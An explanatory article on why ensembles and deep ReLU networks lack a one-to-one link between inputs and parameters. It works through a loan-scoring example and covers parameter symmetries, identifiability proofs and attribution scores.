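# Why ensembles and deep networks have no one-to-one link between inputs and parameters, and why their predictions are hard to explain

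## How linear models, forests, boosted trees and neural networks use their parameters

A predictive model turns measured quantities, called inputs, into a prediction using parameters, which are numbers set by training on past examples. The linear model, the oldest common kind, multiplies each input by its own parameter and adds up the results. This one-to-one link makes a linear model easy to explain, because anyone who has the parameters can work out how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.

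Many modern models, including random forests, gradient boosting and deep neural networks, have no one-to-one link between inputs and parameters. Random forests and gradient boosting are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models. Deep neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple units. In all of these models, each input affects the prediction through many parameters, and most parameters influence the effect of several inputs. People call such a model a black box when they cannot trace its predictions from its parameters, even if they can see every parameter. Lenders, hospitals and courts use predictive models to make decisions about people, who tend to want reasons for those decisions.

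### A loan score with eleven parameters

Lending makes a convenient example because linear models are still common there. A public data set called Give Me Some Credit describes 150,000 borrowers by ten inputs and records whether each of them later fell 90 days or more behind on a debt. The table below applies a linear model to those ten inputs for one imaginary applicant. The coefficients are invented and round, to keep the arithmetic easy. The formula is

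score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

where the x's are the inputs, b₁ to b₁₀ are their coefficients, and b₀ is a constant, here 600. That makes eleven parameters. The lender approves any score of 550 or more.

| Input | Applicant's value | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands) | 5 | +6 | +30 |
| Age (years) | 40 | +0.5 | +20 |
| Dependants | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Share of credit limits in use (%) | 50 | −0.8 | −40 |
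| Debt payments and living costs as a share of income (%) | 30 | −0.5 | −15 |
| Open loans and credit lines | 8 | −1 | −8 |
| Property loans | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −20 | −20 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | −45 | 0 |

The terms add up to −43, so the score is 557, seven points above the cutoff, and the applicant gets the loan. The calculation itself explains the decision. It shows that heavy use of existing credit lowered the score the most, and that a second payment 30 to 59 days late would take off another 20 points, so the loan would be refused.

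Real scorecards look much like this. On one of the two in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), which has hand-chosen brackets, a clean record on payments 30 to 59 days late adds 8 points, one such payment subtracts 14, and two or more subtract 29. Income runs from −3 points in the lowest bracket to +5 in the highest, and every 20 points double the odds of repayment. Each input has its own short list of numbers instead of a single number, so the card can be read the same way as the table. The points come from a logistic regression, the version of the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. According to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has also trained its models by logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason.

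### Where reading the coefficients goes wrong

Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, z, and then converts it into a probability with the S-shaped formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a coefficient has a fixed effect on z but not on p. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coefficient of 1.61, which multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by five for each unit of the input. A person who starts at a risk of 0.10 has odds of 0.11. Multiplying those odds by five gives 0.56, which converts back to a risk of 0.36. Someone who starts at 0.25 ends up at 0.63. If the lender calls anything above 0.5 high-risk, the same one-unit change makes the second person high-risk but not the first. Each input still has its own coefficient, but the coefficient's effect on the probability depends on the person's starting risk.

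Correlated inputs are a bigger problem. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, by the developers of the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the wages of 534 American workers in 1985, again with ten inputs. Older workers earn more in these data, yet the coefficient for age is negative because it describes the effect of age with experience and schooling held fixed. When the model is refitted on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, the coefficients for age and experience vary widely, and when one is positive the other is negative. The coefficient for experience varies less when age is dropped from the model.

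In the first five records of the data set, age equals exactly years of schooling plus years of experience plus six, and the averages over all 534 workers fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. So one can add any amount to the coefficients for schooling and experience, subtract it from the coefficient for age, adjust the constant, and get nearly the same predictions. Because these settings fit the data almost equally well, a slightly different sample can produce different coefficients. The coefficient for age describes how the prediction changes when someone gets a year older while their schooling and experience stay fixed, which is hard to imagine.

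A coefficient therefore depends partly on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may show a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The three late-payment counts in the loan model are prone to the same problem. If the lender removed one of them, the other two would probably absorb some of its effect, and their coefficients would change even though the borrowers were the same.

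Units also cause mistakes, even among experts. scikit-learn's tutorial fits the logarithm of the wage but describes the schooling coefficient, 0.0547, as a raise of about five cents an hour for each year of school. The logarithm is base ten, so the coefficient means about 13 per cent more pay for each year. None of these readings is causal. If capable people stay in school longer, the schooling coefficient partly measures their capability.

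These problems all leave each input with its own parameter, but interactions do not. In an interaction, the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A plain linear model cannot represent this, and Molnar points out in *Disadvantages*, a teaching text on linear regression, that the modeller has to construct each interaction by hand as an extra input. Suppose the lender adds the product of income and credit use, with a coefficient of −0.05. Another thousand of monthly income, which used to add 6 points to anyone's score, now adds 6 − 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 points for the applicant in the table and 1.5 points for someone using 90 per cent of their credit. The new term takes 12.5 points off the applicant's score, and the arithmetic does not determine how to divide those points between income and credit use.

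Even a model much simpler than a neural network can lack a one-to-one link between inputs and parameters. With ten inputs, a model that includes every input, the product of every pair and an intercept has 56 parameters. Each input appears in ten terms, its own and nine products. Allowing products of any number of inputs brings the total to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 terms.

### One tree, then five hundred

A decision tree produces interactions without anyone asking for them. It divides the applicants into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. An invented tree for the loan example might first separate applicants who have ever been 90 days late, and predict a 40 per cent chance of default for them. It might split the rest by whether they use more than 60 per cent of their credit, predicting 3 per cent for those who do not. Among those who do, a last split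 on income gives 16 per cent below 4,000 a month and 9 per cent above. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and the formula is

T(x) = c₁·[x in R₁] + c₂·[x in R₂] + … + c_J·[x in R_J]

where R₁ to R_J are the groups, c₁ to c_J are their predictions, and each bracket equals 1 if the applicant falls in that group and 0 otherwise. The parameters, as Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, lists them, are the choice of input at each split, the location of the split, and the average outcome in each leaf.

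Income doesn't affect this tree's prediction for the applicant in the table, because 50 per cent credit use leads straight to the 3 per cent leaf. For another applicant, income nearly doubles the predicted risk. The 16 per cent figure is the default rate for people with a particular combination of record, credit use and income, so it can't be attributed to any one of those inputs. The Stanford lecture slides *Tree-based Methods* show the same pattern in a tree for baseball salaries, where a player's hits last season matter only after four and a half years in the major leagues.

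To grow a tree, the training procedure tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the split that most reduces the error, and then repeats the search inside each resulting group. It never revises an earlier split. Searching all possible trees would take far too much computation, so the result may not be the best tree. It can still be small enough to fit on a page. *Tree-based Methods* grows an oversized tree from 13 inputs for 303 heart patients, then trims it to six leaves.

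The trouble with single trees is accuracy, and the usual remedy is to grow many. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, draws a new data set from the old one at random, allowing repeats, so that about two-thirds of the borrowers appear in it at least once. It grows a tree on that sample and starts again. With 500 trees the prediction is

f(x) = (1/500) · [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₅₀₀(x)]

or, for a yes-or-no answer, whichever answer most of the trees give. Averaging steadies the prediction because the errors of different trees partly cancel. They cancel better when the trees differ, so a random forest adds one restriction: at each split the procedure may consider only a few randomly chosen inputs, typically about the square root of the total. For ten inputs that means three.

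Because of that restriction, the most informative input is unavailable at seven out of ten splits, and the tree uses a weaker or correlated input instead. How often the forest uses an input is therefore a poor guide to how much that input matters.

Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but it grows them in sequence, each on the errors that the earlier ones have left. Take a borrower who defaulted, coded as 1. In Poretschkin's training data 6.7 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so the model can start by predicting 0.067 for everybody, which leaves an error of 0.933 for this person. The first tree might place the borrower in a leaf where the average error is 0.30. The procedure adds only a fraction of that, say a tenth, and the prediction rises to 0.097. The second tree then has an error of 0.903 to work on. After 500 rounds

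f(x) = f₀ + λ·T₁(x) + λ·T₂(x) + … + λ·T₅₀₀(x)

with f₀ the starting value and λ the fraction, here 0.1. Friedman generalised the idea from plain errors to other measures of fit by training each tree on the direction in which the predictions should move to improve that measure. For yes-or-no outcomes the sum then stands for log-odds, and the S-shaped conversion comes back with it.

Forests and boosted trees use roughly the same formula, but their individual trees mean different things. Each tree in a forest is a complete loan model, though a mediocre one. Tree 412 in a boosted model corrects the sum of the 411 trees before it, so a leaf value of 0.004 in that tree means very little on its own.

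A full tree of depth six has 63 splits and 64 leaves, so five hundred such trees have 31,500 splits and 32,000 leaf values. The model splits on each of the ten inputs about 3,150 times on average, at many different cut-offs, and each leaf value depends jointly on up to six inputs. An explanation of how income affects the predictions has to cover all of the roughly 3,150 splits on income and, for each one, the earlier splits that lead an applicant to it.

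The depth of the trees causes this much more than their number does. Suppose each of the 500 trees had just one split. Each tree would then use a single input, and adding together the trees that use the same input would give one step-shaped curve for that input. The whole model would be ten curves that could be printed, with no interactions and no shared parameters. Such a model can still predict well. *Tree-based Methods* reports that, on gene-activity data from 349 patients, boosting with one-split trees told cancer from normal tissue slightly better than boosting with deeper trees, and both did slightly better than a random forest. The differences were within the margin of error and come from one data set, so the comparison supports only the modest claim that an ensemble of hundreds of trees can be readable, sometimes without losing accuracy.

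Friedman described boosted trees in general as interpretable, but he was referring to extra tools that summarise a finished model, not to reading its parameters.

### A small neural network

The network for the loan example has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units (neurons) each, and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols,

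h = max(0, Wx + a)
g = max(0, Vh + c)
output = u·g + d

where x holds the ten inputs, h and g hold the values of the 64 neurons in each hidden layer, W, V and u are weights, and a, c and d are biases. The first layer has 10 × 64 weights and 64 biases, 704 in all. The second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160, and the output 64 + 1 = 65. The total is 4,929.

Only 640 of the network's 4,929 parameters are tied to a particular input, 64 to each. The other 4,289, or 87 per cent, are not specific to any input. Income reaches the output along 64 × 64 = 4,096 paths. Each path multiplies three weights, and the last two are also used by paths from the other nine inputs.

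The zeroing step creates the interactions. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2 × income − 0.1 × credit use − 3), with income in thousands. For the applicant in the table, it outputs 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, and a small rise in income increases the output. At 80 per cent credit use, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and another 400 of monthly income would not change that. Without the zeroing step, any number of layers would reduce to one linear model.

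As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear model. If 30 neurons in the first hidden layer and 25 in the second are active for an applicant, the effect of income near that applicant is a single number, the sum of 750 products of weights. Ten such numbers, one for each input, and a constant make eleven parameters again. They hold for that applicant and for others with the same active neurons, but may be different for anyone else.

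| Model | Numbers set in training | Where income enters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 1 coefficient |
| Linear with all pairs | 56 | 10 coefficients |
| 500 one-split trees | 500 cut-offs, 1,000 leaf values | about 50 splits, none involving another input |
| 500 trees of depth six | 31,500 cut-offs, 32,000 leaf values | about 3,150 splits, combined with splits on other inputs |
| 10-64-64-1 network | 4,929 | 64 weights directly, then all later layers |

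The network has far fewer parameters than the deep forest, yet most people would find it harder to read, so the number of parameters cannot be the whole reason. Another reason is how much of the model the training data determine. Poretschkin grades models on this point to work out which fall under the European Union's AI Act. In linear and logistic regression, a person fixes the structure and the data supply only the parameter values. In a decision tree, the data also determine the structure, so nobody knows before training which input a given cut-off will apply to. In a deep network, the data shape the intermediate quantities, the h's and g's above, which have no descriptive names.

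### Many-to-many and many-to-one

"No one-to-one mapping" can mean two things for these models. It can mean that inputs and parameters have a many-to-many link within a single trained model, where an input acts through many parameters and a parameter serves many inputs. A prediction therefore does not break up into one term per input. The phrase can also mean that the relation between parameters and behaviour is many-to-one, because many different parameter settings can compute exactly the same function. A parameter's value may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice among equivalent settings and give no information about the model's loan decisions.

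A one-to-one link between inputs and parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for each function to come from only one parameter setting. Suppose a lender enters income twice, once in dollars and once in thousands of dollars. Each input has its own coefficient, yet infinitely many pairs of coefficients give every applicant the same score, because a change in one coefficient can be offset by a change in the other. The wage data come close to this, since age nearly equals schooling plus experience plus six. The linear model with all 45 pairs has a many-to-many link between inputs and parameters, but as long as the inputs can vary freely, only one setting of its 56 parameters produces any given function.

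Forests and networks have both properties. A tree that splits everyone first on late payments and then on credit use can produce the same four groups as a tree that splits in the opposite order. Renumbering a network's hidden neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change its output.

Surveys of the field do not always distinguish between training runs that end with different parameters but identical behaviour and runs that end with different behaviour. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists the lack of a unique solution as a reason deep models are less transparent, which could refer to either case. The first case doesn't affect loan applicants, though it is inconvenient for anyone studying the weights. In the second, some people would get a loan from one model and a refusal from the other.

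### Three senses of transparency

Whether a model counts as transparent depends on what one wants to do with it. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency, which researchers still use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts its models by them.

The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The linear loan model needs ten multiplications and some addition. One prediction from the deep forest takes 3,000 comparisons, six in each tree, or an hour and forty minutes at two seconds each. The network takes 4,800 multiplications, or more than thirteen hours at ten seconds each. It is doubtful that doing them all would help anyone understand the decision better. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed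 for one prediction. In the forest, for example, a given applicant passes through fewer than a tenth of the splits.

Simulatability depends on a model's size rather than its type. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

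Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The forest meets this requirement fairly well because each of its 31,500 splits is a plain statement such as "income below 3,400". Boosted trees have equally plain splits, but their leaf values are obscure. A hidden neuron's weighted sum of ten inputs has no obvious meaning, though a person who inspects a trained network may find one. Linear models meet the requirement only if their inputs are meaningful, and Lipton observes that they often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy. The scorecards' inputs are mildly processed, since Poretschkin replaces each income bracket with the logarithm of a ratio between good and bad borrowers before fitting the regression.

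The third sense, algorithmic transparency, is about the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, provided no input is a linear combination of the others. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. Trees fall somewhere in between because their training procedure is simple but isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

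*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses of transparency as nested, so that a model a person can simulate must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong on Lipton's definitions. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has only nine parameters, so a person could compute its output by hand. But its neurons might still have no clear meaning, and its training could still get stuck at a poor solution.

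### Complexity and secrecy

A model's parameter count does not measure how hard it is to explain. The 500 one-split trees contain 1,500 numbers but reduce to ten curves, while the nine-parameter network may be impossible to describe. Complex models are still likely to be opaque, and complexity is the main reason the deep forest is hard to explain.

Secrecy is another obstacle to explaining predictions. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues for using simple models in such decisions, applies the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for anyone to understand and to functions that a company keeps secret. Its main example of a secret function is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Experts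 designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret the formula if they could see it. She also reports that typing errors in the inputs appear to be common and have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. With the formula, a defendant's lawyer could redo the calculation and show how an error changed the result. Publishing all 4,929 weights and biases of the loan network would also let a refused applicant redo the calculation and catch such an error, but it would not give the applicant a reason for the refusal.

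## Proofs about whether a model's behaviour fixes its parameters

The loan network has 4,929 weights and biases, and infinitely many settings of them give every applicant exactly the same score. Mathematicians study this with a map that takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Because the scores depend only on the function, nobody can tell from them which of these settings training produced.

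### Rescaling and reordering

The smallest example has one input x and one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies x by 3, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output multiplies what is left by 2. Taking a positive factor out of a ReLU changes nothing, so ReLU(3x − 1) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3), and therefore

2·ReLU(3x − 1) = 6·ReLU(x − 1/3)

At x = 1 both sides equal 4, and below x = 1/3 both equal zero. The weight on x is 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and with a suitable output weight it could be any positive number. The neuron still switches on at x = 1/3, and the slope beyond that point is still 6, the product of the weight on x and the output weight.

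The same change works on any hidden neuron in a ReLU network, with its incoming weights and bias multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by that number. The neuron max(0, 2 × income − 0.1 × credit use − 3) can become max(0, 20 × income − 1 × credit use − 30). In both versions another thousand of monthly income offsets 20 percentage points of credit use, so two weights entering the same neuron can still be compared meaningfully, though weights in different neurons may not be comparable. Deleting all the small weights as unimportant could therefore remove a very important neuron if its incoming weights were tiny and its outgoing weights huge.

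Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! possible orders, about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹. The loan network has two such layers, so it has (64!)² possible orders, about 1.6 × 10¹⁷⁸. It also has 128 free scalings, one for each hidden neuron.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the parameter changes that leave the behaviour of other kinds of network the same. If the neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights but not rescale them. Attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words, allows many more changes. It multiplies two weight matrices together, so one can transform the first by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the second. If each weight matrix has 64 columns, one can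 choose 4,096 numbers in the invertible matrix. This transformation can also mix the columns with one another, so a single column has no fixed meaning, even up to scale.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only quasianalytic maps that send every parameter setting to one that computes the same function. A quasianalytic map is so smooth that its behaviour around one point determines it everywhere.

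They also worked out how much the two symmetries shrink the set of functions. If the weights are bounded, the number of functions needed to approximate, to within ε, everything a network can compute grows like (1/ε)^(S − H), where S is the number of parameters and H the number of hidden neurons. For the loan network, rescaling lowers the exponent from 4,929 to 4,929 − 128 = 4,801, a reduction of only 2.6 per cent.

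### Hidden symmetries

Some parameter settings can allow further changes that leave the network's function the same, even though those changes would alter it at other settings. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls these hidden symmetries and describes four mechanisms that produce them.

A neuron may output zero for every input. The first hidden layer's outputs, h₁ and h₂, are never negative, so a second-layer neuron that computes max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights don't change the network's predictions, and neither does any change to its outgoing weights.

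Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be on together. Suppose x is income in thousands, and the first layer contains h₁ = max(0, x − 5) and h₂ = max(0, x). A second-layer neuron computes max(0, 4 − h₂ + w·h₁). If w is at most 1, this neuron is on only for incomes below 4, while h₁ is on only for incomes above 5, so changing w from 0.9 to −300 doesn't change the neuron's output. If w is greater than 1, the neuron turns on again at high enough incomes.

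A later layer may also erase distinctions that an earlier one made. The first layer might produce quite different outputs for applicants who use 90, 95 and 99 per cent of their credit, and the next layer might then output zero for all of them. The model's behaviour then doesn't fix any parameter that mattered only for those applicants.

The last mechanism resembles the problem with age, schooling and experience in the wage data, but it occurs among neurons inside the network. If one neuron's output always equals the sum of the outputs of two others in its layer, the next layer can shift weight among the three. Here the relation is exact, so the predictions do not change at all.

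To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function. They fed each network many random inputs, recorded how a small change in each parameter would alter each output, and calculated how many of those response patterns were independent. The maximum functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, and a lower value indicates a hidden symmetry. They drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each network size. The table gives the share that reached the maximum when the input dimension equalled the width of the hidden layers.

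| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were much more likely in deeper networks. They seem to be rarer in wider networks, but only when the number of inputs grows too. With the inputs held at five, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks at the maximum. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that with more inputs, the boundaries where neurons switch on are more likely to cross, which leaves fewer pairs of neurons that are never on together.

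These percentages may be somewhat low, because a finite sample of inputs can miss a parameter's effect. The bigger limitation is that all the networks were untrained. Training could raise or lower the figures, so the table doesn't show that 95 per cent or more of trained networks with five hidden layers have hidden symmetries.

### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Parameters are called identifiable if the function a model computes determines them, apart from order and scale. The early identifiability theorems covered smooth S-shaped neurons. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which a minimal network, meaning one with no superfluous neurons, has unique weights up to simple symmetries. Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks in 1994.

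The result for ReLU networks came later. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that it is often possible to recover a deep ReLU network from its outputs, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. Their method looks for kinks, the points where the slope of the output changes abruptly. In the one-neuron example, the slope is 0 up to x = 1/3 and 6 afterwards. The position of the kink shows where the neuron switches on, and the change in slope gives the product of the two weights but not the individual weights, which could be 2 and 3 or 6 and 1, for example.

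With ten inputs, each neuron's kink is a nine-dimensional surface that separates the applicants for whom the neuron is on from those for whom it is off. A first-layer neuron's surface is flat, and its tilt gives the ratios of the neuron's ten weights. A second-layer neuron's surface bends wherever it crosses a first-layer neuron's surface, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. The algorithm queries the network along long random lines to find the kinks, fits a flat surface around each one, and then checks whether the neuron's surface is still flat far away. If it is, the neuron belongs to the first layer; otherwise, the algorithm follows the surface from one bend to the next.

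Rolnick and Körding recovered first-layer weights very accurately in networks with several layers, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Their method also recovered second layers in smaller networks, although it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights because the surfaces of the two neurons that a weight connects never crossed. Keeping the weights secret may therefore not protect a lender's network if outsiders can submit invented applications and see exact scores, although adding noise to the scores defeats the method.

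The method's guarantee is weaker than it first appeared. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar point out that it establishes uniqueness only among parameter settings that meet the same geometric conditions, so a setting that violates them might compute the same function. The method also doesn't determine on which side of the surface each neuron in the last hidden layer is active.

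Later work covered more architectures. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that identifiable settings exist when no layer is wider than the one before it, but they compared those settings only with other generic ones, which excludes special coincidences among the weights. Their result does not cover the loan network, which widens from 10 inputs to 64 neurons. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input, including the loan network. Grillo and Montúfar then proved that any ReLU network with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer has an open set of settings that are identifiable among all settings of that architecture, not just generic ones. An open set has some volume, and a small enough change to any setting in it leaves the parameters identifiable.

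The proof builds such a setting by making each layer's surfaces almost parallel and having the next layer's surfaces cross all of them. Every neuron then has a detectable effect on the function, and small changes to the parameters do not remove the crossings. The largest functional dimension of these architectures is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, which is 4,801 for the loan network.

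The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, nearly all of which have some identifiable settings. It does not mean that most settings are identifiable, and the paper lists the size of the identifiable region as an open question.

### Redundancy without spare neurons

Sussmann's work suggests a natural guess, that parameters fail to be unique only when the network has neurons it could do without. For deep ReLU networks the guess is wrong. Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer are on for every input and output p and q. An output that uses v₁p + v₂q can equally well be written

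v₁·(p + 0.1q) + (v₂ − 0.1v₁)·q

The neuron that computed p now computes p + 0.1q, and adjusted outgoing weights keep the network's output the same. With two or more outputs, the network may need both neurons. Grillo and Montúfar proved that, throughout whole regions of parameter space, parameters can change in this way without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network computes it. Their theorem requires at least two outputs, so it does not apply to the loan network, which has one.

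For one family of networks there is now a complete answer. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers, the first of them no wider than the input. Leaving aside special coincidences among the weights, one can tell whether the parameters are identifiable from the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. Uniqueness fails in exactly three cases:

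- some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on;
- some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, and all the other weights and biases are negative.

In the last and least obvious case, a first-layer threshold has no effect on any prediction. For example, a network's only second-layer neuron might compute max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ − 1), where h₁ = max(0, income − 3) and income is in thousands. This neuron cannot switch on until h₁ exceeds 1, at an income of 4,000. If h₁ becomes max(0, income − 2) and the −1 becomes −2, the neuron still cannot switch on below 4,000, and above 4,000 the two changes cancel. Someone inspecting the first layer would find a threshold at 3,000 in one version and 2,000 in the other, even though both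 versions make the same predictions.

The sign test also gives a rough idea of how often uniqueness fails. By the bounds of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, between 38 and 77 per cent of the parameter space is identifiable for a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent. These are shares of volume, so they may not hold for trained networks, whose weights do not have random signs. The loan network is outside this family because its first hidden layer is wider than its input. For deeper networks, checking each pair of neighbouring layers would not be enough, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct cases in which every pair is identifiable but the whole network is not.

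These theorems all concern networks that compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks almost never do. Near-agreement is much weaker evidence that their parameters match. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which exact agreement on only part of the input space forces the parameters to match. But it also cites an earlier result describing a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink towards zero everywhere, like those of a network with all its weights at zero, even though every parameter setting that could produce those outputs grows without limit.

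### Equivalent trees and forests

A tree's predictions don't determine its structure either. The invented loan tree split first on late payments, then on credit use and last on income. A tree that starts with a different split can make exactly the same predictions if it repeats some of the later splits.

| First split | Splits | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 4 |
| Credit use | 4 | 5 |
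| Income | 5 | 6 |

Income affects the prediction only for people with high credit use and no serious late payment, but someone who saw only the last tree might conclude that it is the main consideration for everybody. Several trees can represent the same function, so the position of a split is a property of the tree rather than of the function.

Any forest can also be turned into a single tree by copying the second tree onto every leaf of the first, the third onto every leaf of the result, and so on, then labelling each final leaf with the average or sum of the leaf values along the way. The difficulty is that this tree can be very large. Two trees with 64 leaves each can produce 4,096 leaves, and 500 such trees could in principle produce 64⁵⁰⁰, a number with 904 digits. Most of those leaves would be impossible to reach, since no income is both below 3,000 and above 4,000. The cut-offs give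 a better limit. About 3,150 on each of ten inputs divide the applicants into at most 3,151¹⁰ boxes, or roughly 10³⁵, and the forest gives everyone in a box the same prediction. The smallest equivalent tree could be far smaller still, because many neighbouring boxes may share a prediction, especially if the forest votes yes or no.

But an ensemble can be clearer than an equivalent single tree. The 500 one-split trees reduce to ten curves, one per input, that are easy to read. If each input has 50 different cut-offs and its curve steps up or down at every one, an equivalent single tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 51¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) boxes that the cut-offs create.

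### Does this make predictions hard to explain?

If many parameter settings give the same model, the parameters are partly arbitrary. A symmetry can leave a single weight with no meaning on its own, and hidden symmetries can do the same to a threshold or even a whole neuron. This does not by itself show that the model's predictions cannot be explained.

The second step does not follow, because a symmetry leaves every prediction unchanged. If a refused applicant asks whether another 500 of monthly income would have changed the decision, every equivalent parameter setting gives the same answer. The eleven numbers that describe the network around that applicant are also the same in all these settings. The linear model that includes income twice has many equivalent settings too, but this makes it no harder to explain, because the two income terms can be combined.

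Removing the symmetries would not help much to explain a refusal either. To compare recovered weights with the true ones, Rolnick and Körding scaled each neuron's incoming weights to a total length of one and matched up the neurons. A lender could use the same scaling and list the neurons in a standard order. If the loan network's parameters were identifiable, only one list of weights would then be correct. But that list would still contain thousands of weights, each used in processing all ten inputs, so it would bring the refused applicant no closer to a reason.

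Uniqueness might even be a disadvantage for someone who wants a readable model. The one-split trees show that people may be able to follow a function in one form but not in another. When a network's parameters are identifiable, the only other networks with the same architecture that compute the same function are reordered or rescaled copies. A clearer form would have to be a different kind of model, and these theorems don't show whether one exists.

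The lack of uniqueness most affects people who study the inside of a network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a hidden layer means more when the function allows only one version of it. Researchers can often undo reordering, for instance by matching up the neurons of separately trained networks. Being able to replace p with p + 0.1q is a more serious problem, because two researchers could examine networks that make identical predictions and correctly describe the same neuron in different ways.

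## Proofs about what one score per input can and cannot say

An attribution score is a number assigned to one input as its share of a prediction. The best-known kinds depend only on a model's outputs, so every equivalent parameter setting gives the same scores. The linear loan model offered a list of ten numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score. Attribution scores provide a similar list for more complex models, but it leaves out a lot when inputs interact.

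### Main effects and interactions

Trees and networks compose functions, feeding the result of one calculation into another. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and a neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the neuron multiplies the inputs even though each has its own weight. With ten such inputs, max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) multiplies all ten. Even if each neuron took only two values, a second layer could multiply two of these products, combining four inputs, and a third layer could combine eight.

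Statisticians keep track of this by splitting a function into one term for every set of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. When the inputs are independent, the main effect fᵢ is the average prediction for people with a given value of input i, minus f₀. The pair term fᵢⱼ is the average prediction for people with given values of both inputs, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Terms for larger sets of inputs follow the same pattern. With p inputs there are 2ᵖ terms, or 1,024 for the loan data.

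This gives one way to divide the 12.5 points that the product of income and credit use took off the applicant's score. Suppose the two inputs are independent, income averages 6,000 a month and credit use averages 40 per cent. The product term, −0.05 × income (in thousands) × credit use (in per cent), then averages −12 points. The applicant's income of 5,000 has a main effect of +2, the credit use of 50 per cent has a main effect of −3, and the pair term is +0.5. Added to the average of −12, these give −12.5. The division would be different for a population with different averages.

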